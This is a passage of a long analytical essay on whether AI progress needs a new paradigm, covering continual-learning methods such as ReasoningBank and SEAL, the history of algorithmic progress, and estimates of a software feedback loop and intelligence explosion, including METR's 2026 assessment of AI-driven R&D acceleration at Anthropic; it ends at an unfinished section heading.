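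Research judgement is much harder to score, because nobody knows in advance which question is the right one. Some research needs little judgement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) report Greenblatt's remark that people often improve training data by making a change, training a model and checking the result, which automated researchers could also do. Choosing which of many small results deserves an enormous training run is harder, and a good score on well-defined experiments doesn't show that an AI can do it.

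Continual learning gets the most attention, partly because it might help with the other gaps. An AI that learned from each mistake would become more reliable, and one that had spent years on a research problem might develop better judgement about it.

### Why a model doesn't learn on the job

A model's weights change during training but not during use. The model can work with a document for as long as the text stays in its context, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, but the network is unchanged when the conversation ends. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes language models as powerful but static.

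A company could in principle keep training a model while people use it. The main technical obstacle is that the same weights store everything the model knows, so an update that teaches it one thing can damage something else it knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In practice, a company that tests its models for safety before release would also have to keep testing them as they changed, and one that serves millions of people from a single set of weights would have to decide whose experiences to include in training.

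Developers can avoid these problems by leaving the model's weights unchanged and storing lessons as text outside the model. They can also tackle the problems directly by letting the model prepare its own training material and then updating its weights.

### Lessons kept as notes

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a memory made of written notes. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The agent then writes a few short notes about what worked or, if it failed, what to avoid. When a new task arrives, the software finds the most similar earlier tasks and adds their notes to the agent's instructions.

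On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as shops and forums, the notes raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also finished in fewer steps. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 percentage points.

The agents learned from failure as well as success. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without notes, 46.5% with notes on its successes alone, and 49.7% with notes on its failures too. The judge was right only 73% of the time, but its accuracy seemed to matter little, since the agent did about equally well when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90%.

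Notes also made extra computing power more useful. Given five attempts at each shopping task and a procedure for picking the best, the agent improved from 49.7% to 55.1% with notes, but only from 39.0% to 42.2% without them.

These gains are real but fall far short of what people mean by learning a job. Across WebArena, the notes prevented between 8% and 14% of failures. On the 29 tasks that involved several websites, where lessons have to carry over from one site to another, each model completed only one or two more tasks with the notes. On Mind2Web, another web benchmark, the notes raised the share of whole tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed in unfamiliar subject areas from 1.0% to 1.6%. Newer models would presumably score much higher with or without notes, so the improvement is more informative than the scores themselves.

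A note can remind an agent to do something it can already do, but it can't easily supply a skill that takes practice, just as reading an excellent page of advice about the violin doesn't enable someone to play it. ReasoningBank also only adds notes. Ouyang and colleagues kept this part simple on purpose, but an agent that worked for years would need some way to merge its notes and discard the bad ones.

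### Lessons trained into the weights

Zweiger and colleagues' SEAL system does change the model's weights. The model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. A training program fine-tunes the model on those statements, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. An earlier stage of reinforcement learning teaches the model to write statements it can learn from. In that stage, the model writes five versions for each passage, and training makes it more likely to write statements like those in the version that led to the best test result.

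The model that Zweiger and colleagues started with answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without the passage. Fine-tuning it on the passage raised this only to 33.5%, while fine-tuning it on its own statements raised it to 39.7%. Adding the preparatory stage raised the score to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% the model reached with statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. So about half of the improvement came from having the model restate the material, before any training in how to do so.

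Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on visual puzzles, with a very small model that chose its own training settings for each puzzle. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before the reinforcement learning and none when the weights stayed fixed. But the test used only eight puzzles, which they had selected because this model could solve them with the right settings. With settings designed by people, the model solved all eight.

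SEAL's main weakness is forgetting. When the model learned one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell but didn't collapse. *STABLE* (2025) describes an extension of SEAL with a gate that checks each update and rejects or scales down those that cause too much forgetting. This may well help, but a strict gate preserves old knowledge partly by limiting what the model can learn.

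SEAL is also slow. Each candidate update takes 30 to 45 seconds to test, so two rounds with 50 passages and five versions of each would take four to six hours if the tests ran one at a time. That is for a small model and about a hundred paragraphs of reading. The method also needs questions with known answers for every passage, which aren't available in most jobs.

Neither ReasoningBank nor SEAL required a new kind of network, so existing methods can make some progress on continual learning. It is less clear whether refining those methods would be enough. Forgetting is an old problem that affects neural networks in general, which is some reason to doubt that refinement will remove it.

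Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the companies' behaviour suggests that no solution is close. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he points out that they pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. This effort would be wasted if an AI that learned like a person were about to arrive, because such an AI could learn these skills at work. The companies might just want the revenue in the meantime, but they do seem to be planning for models that can't teach themselves.

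People who think ordinary improvements are enough can reply that AI doesn't have to learn the way people do. A company can collect records of what its agents did and train the next model on them a few months later. This is slower than learning on the job, but every copy of the new model starts with the lessons.

### Learning from fewer examples

Leading models train on trillions of words, thousands of times more than a person encounters in a lifetime. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that developers have made much progress in narrowing this gap. He thinks they have mostly given models more and better data, and used computing power to produce it.

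Making a model larger lets it learn more from the same data, but only up to a point. In a formula DeepMind fitted in 2022, the part of a model's error that training can remove is *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28, where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of data, and *A* and *B* are constants. If a developer starts with the most efficient balance of model size and data, then makes the model infinitely large, the first term disappears and the model can reach the same error with about 8.5 times less data. If the formula holds that far, size alone can't close a gap of several thousand times.

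However, the size of the gap depends on what one counts as data. A person also spends years seeing, hearing and touching things, and starts with a brain that natural selection has already shaped. One participant in the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* thought brains do learn from much less data in the sense that matters, but agreed that the comparison is hard to make precise.

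Of the four gaps, this one seems the most likely to need a new idea. Developers have mostly worked around it so far. That is easier in subjects like mathematics, where a program can generate endless problems and check the answers, than in a job where each attempt takes a month.

### The odds of a new paradigm

Some prominent researchers think AI needs a new idea. According to Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten, LeCun and Marcus both think the field went wrong with language models. LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may still use deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, while Marcus expects it to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, has a related view. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another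 age of research from 2026.

Alexander argues that none of this makes human-level AI remote. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that estimates the wait for the next advance from the time since the last one. One way to justify the rule is to assume that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. If the last advance was *t* years ago and the gap lasts *T* years, the fraction that has already passed, *t*/*T*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next advance arrives within *x* years if *T* is at most *t* + *x*, which means that *t*/*T* is at least *t*/(*t* + *x*). The chance of that is 1 − *t*/(*t* + *x*), or *x*/(*t* + *x*).

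Alexander applied the rule to the transformer and to deep learning. Applying it to other items on his list of landmarks gives very different answers:

| If AI needs an advance as big as | Years since, in 2026 | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning before an answer (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% |
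| The multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% |

The result therefore depends heavily on how big an advance AI needs, which is the question in dispute. It also assumes that one advance is enough. If advances as big as the transformer arrive at random, about once every nine years on average, the chance of at least one within three years is 28%, close to Alexander's 25%, but the chance of at least two is under 5%.

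That comparison also shows that Lindy's law is more trustworthy for the next few years than for the long run. Assuming instead that advances arrive at random hardly changes the near-term estimates, but it changes the long-run ones enormously. Lindy's law gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for the next advance comparable to the transformer, while the random-arrival model gives about one in 8,000.

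Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule suggests, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them. But he says the leading companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. In that case, most of the extra researchers might do little to bring a new paradigm closer.

He also argues that any delay would be short, because new paradigms have let scaling continue in the past after an older method stopped benefiting from it. If language models stop improving, he expects companies to spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have before progress resumes where it left off. This seems plausible if one of those proposals works, but the argument gives no reason to expect a delay of only months if none does.

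### Would it arrive suddenly?

Byrnes also expects a new paradigm, but one that doesn't build on language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models get almost all of their power from imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but limits them to what people already know. Children don't depend on imitation in the same way. Those who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text would not.

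An AI that had to work everything out for itself would probably look unimpressive for a long time, especially compared with language models. Byrnes thinks its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems by the time it could do something language models couldn't. He compares it to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more. Byrnes expects the new method to go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most two years, and he wouldn't rule out this happening in a single training run. He estimates that this stretch would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he says AI 2027 assumes millions.

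Critics reply that weaker versions would come first. An early version might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to do the same work, but somebody would run it anyway because the data centres exist. It could automate large parts of AI research well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Developers could also make the new method's progress smoother by combining it with language models or by training it first through imitation, as AlphaGo learned from human experts' games before it played against itself.

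Byrnes doubts that imitation would help much. He writes that if Alice hears something she doesn't understand, she says "huh?" and doesn't just start repeating it. An AI that learned to repeat it might sound competent sooner without understanding more.

The critics can also argue that half-finished versions of the brain ought to do something, because natural selection built it in steps that each had to be useful. But engineers might add the parts in a different order. A steam engine copied part by part from a finished one may not run until the last part is in, even though the first steam engines were useful.

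Byrnes's most interesting argument is that progress can be gradual only if something holds the new AI back. Someone who thinks like Christiano would expect developers to make up for the AI's other weaknesses early, by giving it more artificial neurons, running it faster or making many copies. Byrnes answers that there would still have to be a bottleneck that lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

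The critics point to efficiency. If an early version used a thousand times as much computing power as necessary, and developers tripled its efficiency every year, removing the waste would take more than six years. Whether this is realistic depends on how learning methods usually improve. Byrnes is therefore interested in the history of language models, although he expects something else to replace them.

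### Many small changes or a few large ones?

An earlier study estimated that training a language model to a given level of performance took 22,000 times less computing power in 2023 than in 2012. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it needed. Most of the individual changes had given less than a twofold gain. Together, and including the switch to the transformer itself, the changes gave a gain of 7.9 times at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have suggested 21.7 times, so this method can exaggerate the combined effect of individual improvements.

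They then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one, so the advantage of this one invention grew as the models improved.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023 and calculated a total gain of about 3,360 times. The transformer contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla, a better balance between model size and data that DeepMind worked out in 2022, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else in the calculation contributed about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and Chinchilla for another 16%.

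This is a very long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights, and the answer depends heavily on how well LSTMs would have scaled, which few people have studied. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and it leaves out reasoning models and most improvements in data. Still, the result casts doubt on the usual view that progress came from a steady stream of new ideas. If developers had invented nothing after the transformer and had only trained larger ones, each new model would still have had a bigger advantage over an LSTM, and anyone who used LSTMs as the baseline would have recorded steady algorithmic progress.

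Anson Ho, who led the earlier study, similarly suggests in Epoch AI's later *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured progress might come from scaling up a few such changes, or from better data.

Patel and Han tested the importance of data. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Over the period, better text made training 12.0 times more efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Every recipe used a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the biggest change, which was the introduction of the transformer itself. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text probably matters less for large models, which have room to learn from worse material. They also think the main value of better recipes was that they made enormous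 training runs possible, which fits Alexander's view of what new ideas in AI are for.

Byrnes reaches similar conclusions in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He credits the transformer with a huge improvement, and all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 with perhaps another tenfold improvement. One of his examples is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original. Byrnes suggests this 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from fuller use of the chips.

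Making fuller use of the chips takes many small changes. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, someone made training 9% faster in 2024 by updating a standard piece of software. Twenty gains of that size, compounded, would make training 5.6 times as fast. But Byrnes points out that these gains are limited, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

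*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a different view from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says that companies regularly find many improvements of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and occasionally one of about 10x, for a total of around 4x a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some hardware improvements twice, but admits that he has never trained a language model himself and feels strange lecturing Amodei about it. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that Byrnes had left reinforcement learning out of his efficiency figures. A small model with this training can match a much larger one without it, so reinforcement learning could reasonably count as a large gain.

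DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, shows how much a group of such improvements can reduce the computation needed for training. Its final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits several techniques for this, including a more efficient form of attention (the part of a transformer that relates words to one another) and less precise arithmetic. None of them replaced the transformer, and the most useful ones worked best at large scale.

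This history gives both sides some support. In the core learning method, most of the measured gain before 2023 came from one invention, as those who expect a breakthrough would predict. Data and engineering improved through many smaller changes, and language models would be much worse without them. Byrnes thinks his new kind of AI would need little data or computing power and so could skip most of that work. If he's wrong, its developers may face years of the same slow improvements.

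The transformer's history also suggests that people might get little warning. Its advantage over older networks was fairly small in small models, and Gundlach and colleagues note that some methods might do worse than existing ones until somebody scales them up. A weak version of the next important idea could therefore come first, as Byrnes's critics expect, but go unrecognised, and it might already have been published.

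## Can ordinary improvements add up to a rapid takeoff?

AI could start improving much faster without another breakthrough like the transformer. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, each improvement in AI speeds up the research that leads to the next. This software feedback loop could run on the small gains that companies already make, such as cleaner training data and faster code. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the loop could bring extremely fast progress without any sudden jump in ability.

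Forethought, a non-profit research group, asks what would happen if hardware stayed fixed once AI could do all the research. New chip factories and data centres take a long time to build, but a company can run better software on its existing computers right away. If software improvements alone can sustain the loop, a shortage of chips won't prevent a rapid takeoff.

### How fast would the loop run?

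Forethought explains the loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. Later ideas are harder to find, so suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The two AIs then need three months to write the next six papers, and the four AIs that follow need four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

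Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first doubling takes 2 months, the second 1.5 and the third about 1.1, and the infinite series adds up to 8 months. Physical limits would slow progress long before efficiency became infinite, but efficiency could still improve enormously first, without any single paper containing a breakthrough.

Researchers describe the difference with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. *r* is about 0.63 in the first example and 1.71 in the second.

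Each doubling of software efficiency requires cumulative research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. If research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, the AIs do twice as much research per month as they did at the same point in the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

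Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. If the first doubling under the loop also takes six months, the results are:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | Length of the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 | About 12 years | Never ends |
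| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | About 3 years | About 55 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | About 20 months | About 20 months |

Fully automating AI research therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it might not, because ideas can get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, as happens when *r* is 0.8.

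An *r* above 1 isn't enough for a rapid takeoff. When *r* is 1.2, efficiency grows by a factor of about 4.4 in the first year, compared with 4 if each doubling kept taking six months. The factor is only about 5.8 when *r* is 2, and it is still 3.6 when *r* is 0.8. After a year of imprecise measurements, it could be hard to tell these cases apart.

The starting speed matters as much as *r*. Forethought roughly guesses that the doubling time might fall to a month or two once AI does all the research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes research, based on interviews with AI researchers, which suggests that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. That would shorten a six-month doubling time to between three months and nine days. If the first doubling takes one month, the whole series of doublings lasts about nine months when *r* is 1.2 and less than four when *r* is 2.

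A loop that is slowing down can still be fast for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes 32 times as efficient in about ten months. A loop with an *r* of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months would take two years to get that far. Forethought thinks the slowing loop would progress roughly as fast as leading AI systems do now, though current progress also comes from better hardware and more spending. But the systems in the slowing loop would already be able to do AI research without people.

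### How large is *r*?

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also reports Epoch's central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for problems such as scheduling), 1.6 for reducing the data AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

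A rougher calculation for algorithms in general suggests an *r* of 4, because their median efficiency improved by 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular caution.

It then makes two upward adjustments. Developers can combine better training with other improvements, such as a better harness or faster ways of running the same model, and this might double *r*. Some software improvements also give AI new abilities rather than reducing the computing power needed for existing ones, which might double *r* again. Forethought's best guess for the present is an *r* of about 1 to 4. It lowers this to 0.5 to 2 for a loop with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power every year, which may have led to some of their discoveries.

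Within that range, a value of 0.5 means each doubling takes twice as long as the last, while a value of 2 means a runaway loop in which doublings come faster and faster. Forethought thinks there is at least a decent chance of a runaway loop if nobody intervenes, but says that nobody can be confident either way. Its adjustments rest on judgement, and most of the underlying data concern how efficiently people can train a system, not how efficiently they can run it afterwards.

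More recent data haven't narrowed the range much. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly improvement in AI software efficiency, including 2.5 times for pretraining at the largest scale, 3 times for pretraining in general, and 10 times for all software combined. If research effort grew 2.5 times a year, roughly as fast as staff numbers at leading companies, these estimates would imply *r* values of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.5. The highest implies a loop that would run away quickly, while the lowest is right on the threshold.

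Gundlach and colleagues' work on the transformer raises another problem. If much of the measured progress came from one invention that works better at larger scales, then some of the progress that these calculations attribute to researchers came from growth in computing power.

### A takeoff in under a year

In an earlier model for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson, who now works at Forethought, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional. He gave about a 15% chance that this would take less than a year even without any discontinuity, and about a 60% chance that it would take less than five. When he included the possibility of a discontinuity, the chance of it taking less than a year rose to about 25%.

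Most of his interval comes before AI reaches human level, so it isn't quite a takeoff in the usual sense. He thought going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

Davidson's model multiplies the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the software, and he calls the result "effective compute". His best guess was that AI able to do all tasks would need 10,000 times as much of it as AI able to do 20% of them. He expected effective compute to grow more than 5-fold a year over this period, and possibly 100-fold. AI would cross the gap in 5.7 years at 5-fold growth and in two years at 100-fold growth. So his best guess about the gap doesn't lead to a takeoff in under a year, even at the faster rate.

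The gap might be much smaller, though. A human brain has about three times as many connections as a chimpanzee's, and training a neural network three times as large takes about ten times as much computing power. If chimpanzees could do less than 20% of human tasks even with the right training, a tenfold increase might be enough to go from that level to all human tasks. At a growth rate of 100 times a year, that would take six months.

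This part of the argument has all the problems of comparing AI with apes. Davidson himself gives a good reason to expect a larger gap, which is that AI is much better at some tasks than others. It might do 20% of the world's cognitive work by being fast, tireless and good at memorising, and still be far from able to do the rest. People have probably automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, mostly in farming, with machines that were nowhere near able to do everything.

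The software feedback loop affects Davidson's result because AI helps with research well before it can do all of it, so each ordinary improvement makes later ones arrive sooner. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of tasks across the economy would make AI research at least 1.3 times as fast, and perhaps 1.8 times. In his simulations, automation shortened the interval by a factor of about 2.5.

### What could slow it down?

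AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its products. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would have to divide the same chips among them.

Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the answer is clear, and work on things that need little computing power, such as the harness. They could also test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

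But OpenAI was predicting how a method it already understood would behave at a larger scale. Small experiments might miss another idea like the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale, but they may still be good enough for ordinary improvements. Economists have tried to measure how well more researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the best attempt so far as inconclusive.

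Training time could also slow the loop. Pretraining a leading model can take months, and if each generation can build only a slightly better one, each small improvement requires another long training run. Forethought expects this to delay a runaway loop rather than prevent it, because developers can use part of each improvement to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold efficiency gain left to make the model more powerful.

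The best-known objection is that ideas get harder to find, which *r* already takes into account. Economists have found that industries from farming to semiconductors need more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains how progress can still speed up in calendar time if enough contributors work in parallel and share their results. An ordinary industry has to hire these extra contributors, while in the software feedback loop better software supplies them, though somebody has to keep them from duplicating each other's work.

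Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects more repetition and waste as companies assign more AIs to a problem, making progress look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. Phil Trammell, an economist and one of Cunningham's co-authors, warned in a July 2026 report that limits on parallel work could delay runaway self-improvement even after AI has automated research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites his report.

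Human researchers duplicate work too, so an estimate of *r* based on their numbers already includes some of this loss. Duplication still makes the loop accelerate more slowly. If twice as many researchers produced only 1.74 times as much useful research, and a count of researchers gave an *r* of 1.2, the whole series would last 68 months instead of 55.

Cunningham and colleagues are more worried about parts of the work that AI can't speed up. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and making it 100 times as efficient makes training only 1.98 times as efficient. The gain can't reach 2 because the other process still uses half the original computing power. They therefore expect AI progress to come in spurts, each fading unless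 AI becomes able to help with whatever is limiting progress. Some improvements, such as fuller use of a chip's capacity, also have a natural limit.

Forethought replies that people could spend all their time on the tasks AI can't do. This would help, but the AI systems would soon finish everything else and have to wait for people to finish their tasks.

Even a runaway feedback loop might improve only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the narrow abilities that AI research requires and the broader ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI might become extraordinarily good at making software efficient, where a computer can check the result in minutes, without getting much better at jobs where feedback takes months. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) likewise questions the common assumption that superintelligence in every domain would arrive soon after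 AI automates AI research. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress on narrow tasks could eventually lead to progress on harder ones.

### Was the loop already running in 2026?

METR's time horizons used to be an obvious place to look for acceleration. In METR's figures from January 2026, the 50% horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. That is a large change of pace, but the figures don't show how much of it came from AI helping researchers, because spending was also rising quickly and companies had started to train reasoning models.

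By the spring of 2026 the best model's horizon had reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. The chart therefore can't show whether progress sped up later in the year. It also never measured research ability directly. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, from software problems that take a person a few seconds to research problems designed for an eight-hour day. Even the longest tasks are much shorter than a typical research project.

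AI companies have more direct evidence because they can see what their own staff and models do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The percentage also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, since AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and save little time if the remaining tasks limited the overall pace.

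The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for this speedup as 1.3 to 3 times.

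METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

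METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although Lorica reports that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, these estimates mean that Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in one, and that AI accounted for about 0.8 of the extra year. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that AI working entirely on its own would soon play a larger part.

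In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. But the two figures don't necessarily conflict. Someone who does half of their work 12 times as fast, and the rest at the old speed, finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast.

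Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret some of it. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. His explanation is reasonable, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

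Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports another objection, that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. This is compatible with METR's finding, because steady growth in computing power can produce a lot of progress without explaining why progress sped up. But METR's statement was about training, and companies also need computing power for experiments and for running their AI assistants.

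### Strong enough to sustain itself?

We can't tell from a doubling of pace whether the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic still had human researchers and a growing supply of chips, and AI was taking over more of the work. Its pace could double as AI takes over the easier tasks and then level off.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the loop would have to be to speed up progress without more people or computing power. They concluded that each extra point of AI ability on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9%, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, and 15% to a fourfold gain. They concluded that the loop wasn't yet strong enough, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

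The paper first came out in July 2026, with a later version in September, both before METR's report on Anthropic. In a note for METR (2026), two of its authors stressed that the calculation was very loose and only a first draft. They didn't find overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck that might stop the loop, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, he calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% would have to become only about 1.7 times as large. The multiples come from different models and aren't strictly comparable, but Naam and Cunningham's group evidently disagreed about how much stronger the loop would have to be, even though they agreed it was too weak.

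Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons: AI could automate only short stretches of the research process, each increase in ability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, further acceleration would require exponentially more money and computing power, and progress hadn't yet accelerated. METR's report weakens the last reason but barely affects the others. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but found that each unit of it has also become more expensive.

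People who expect a rapid takeoff can point out that recent forecasts have been too low. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic's estimate rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 within a few weeks, and METR later estimated 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation would put full automation less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

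The companies also take the possibility seriously. Hyperdimensional reports that shortly before METR's report came out, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point wasn't inevitable.

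In September, more than 20 researchers published a paper called *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'* ("Millions of digital researchers"), they believe that within the next few years AI could fully automate research projects that now take people months, and that a single organisation might then command the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They urged governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion starts, because there may be no time afterwards.

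The figure of millions depends on how much computation each AI needs to do a researcher's work. Forethought makes a similar estimate but notes that the first AIs to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people. That would still be a very large research staff, and it would grow as the software became more efficient.

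### Could automated researchers find the missing breakthrough?

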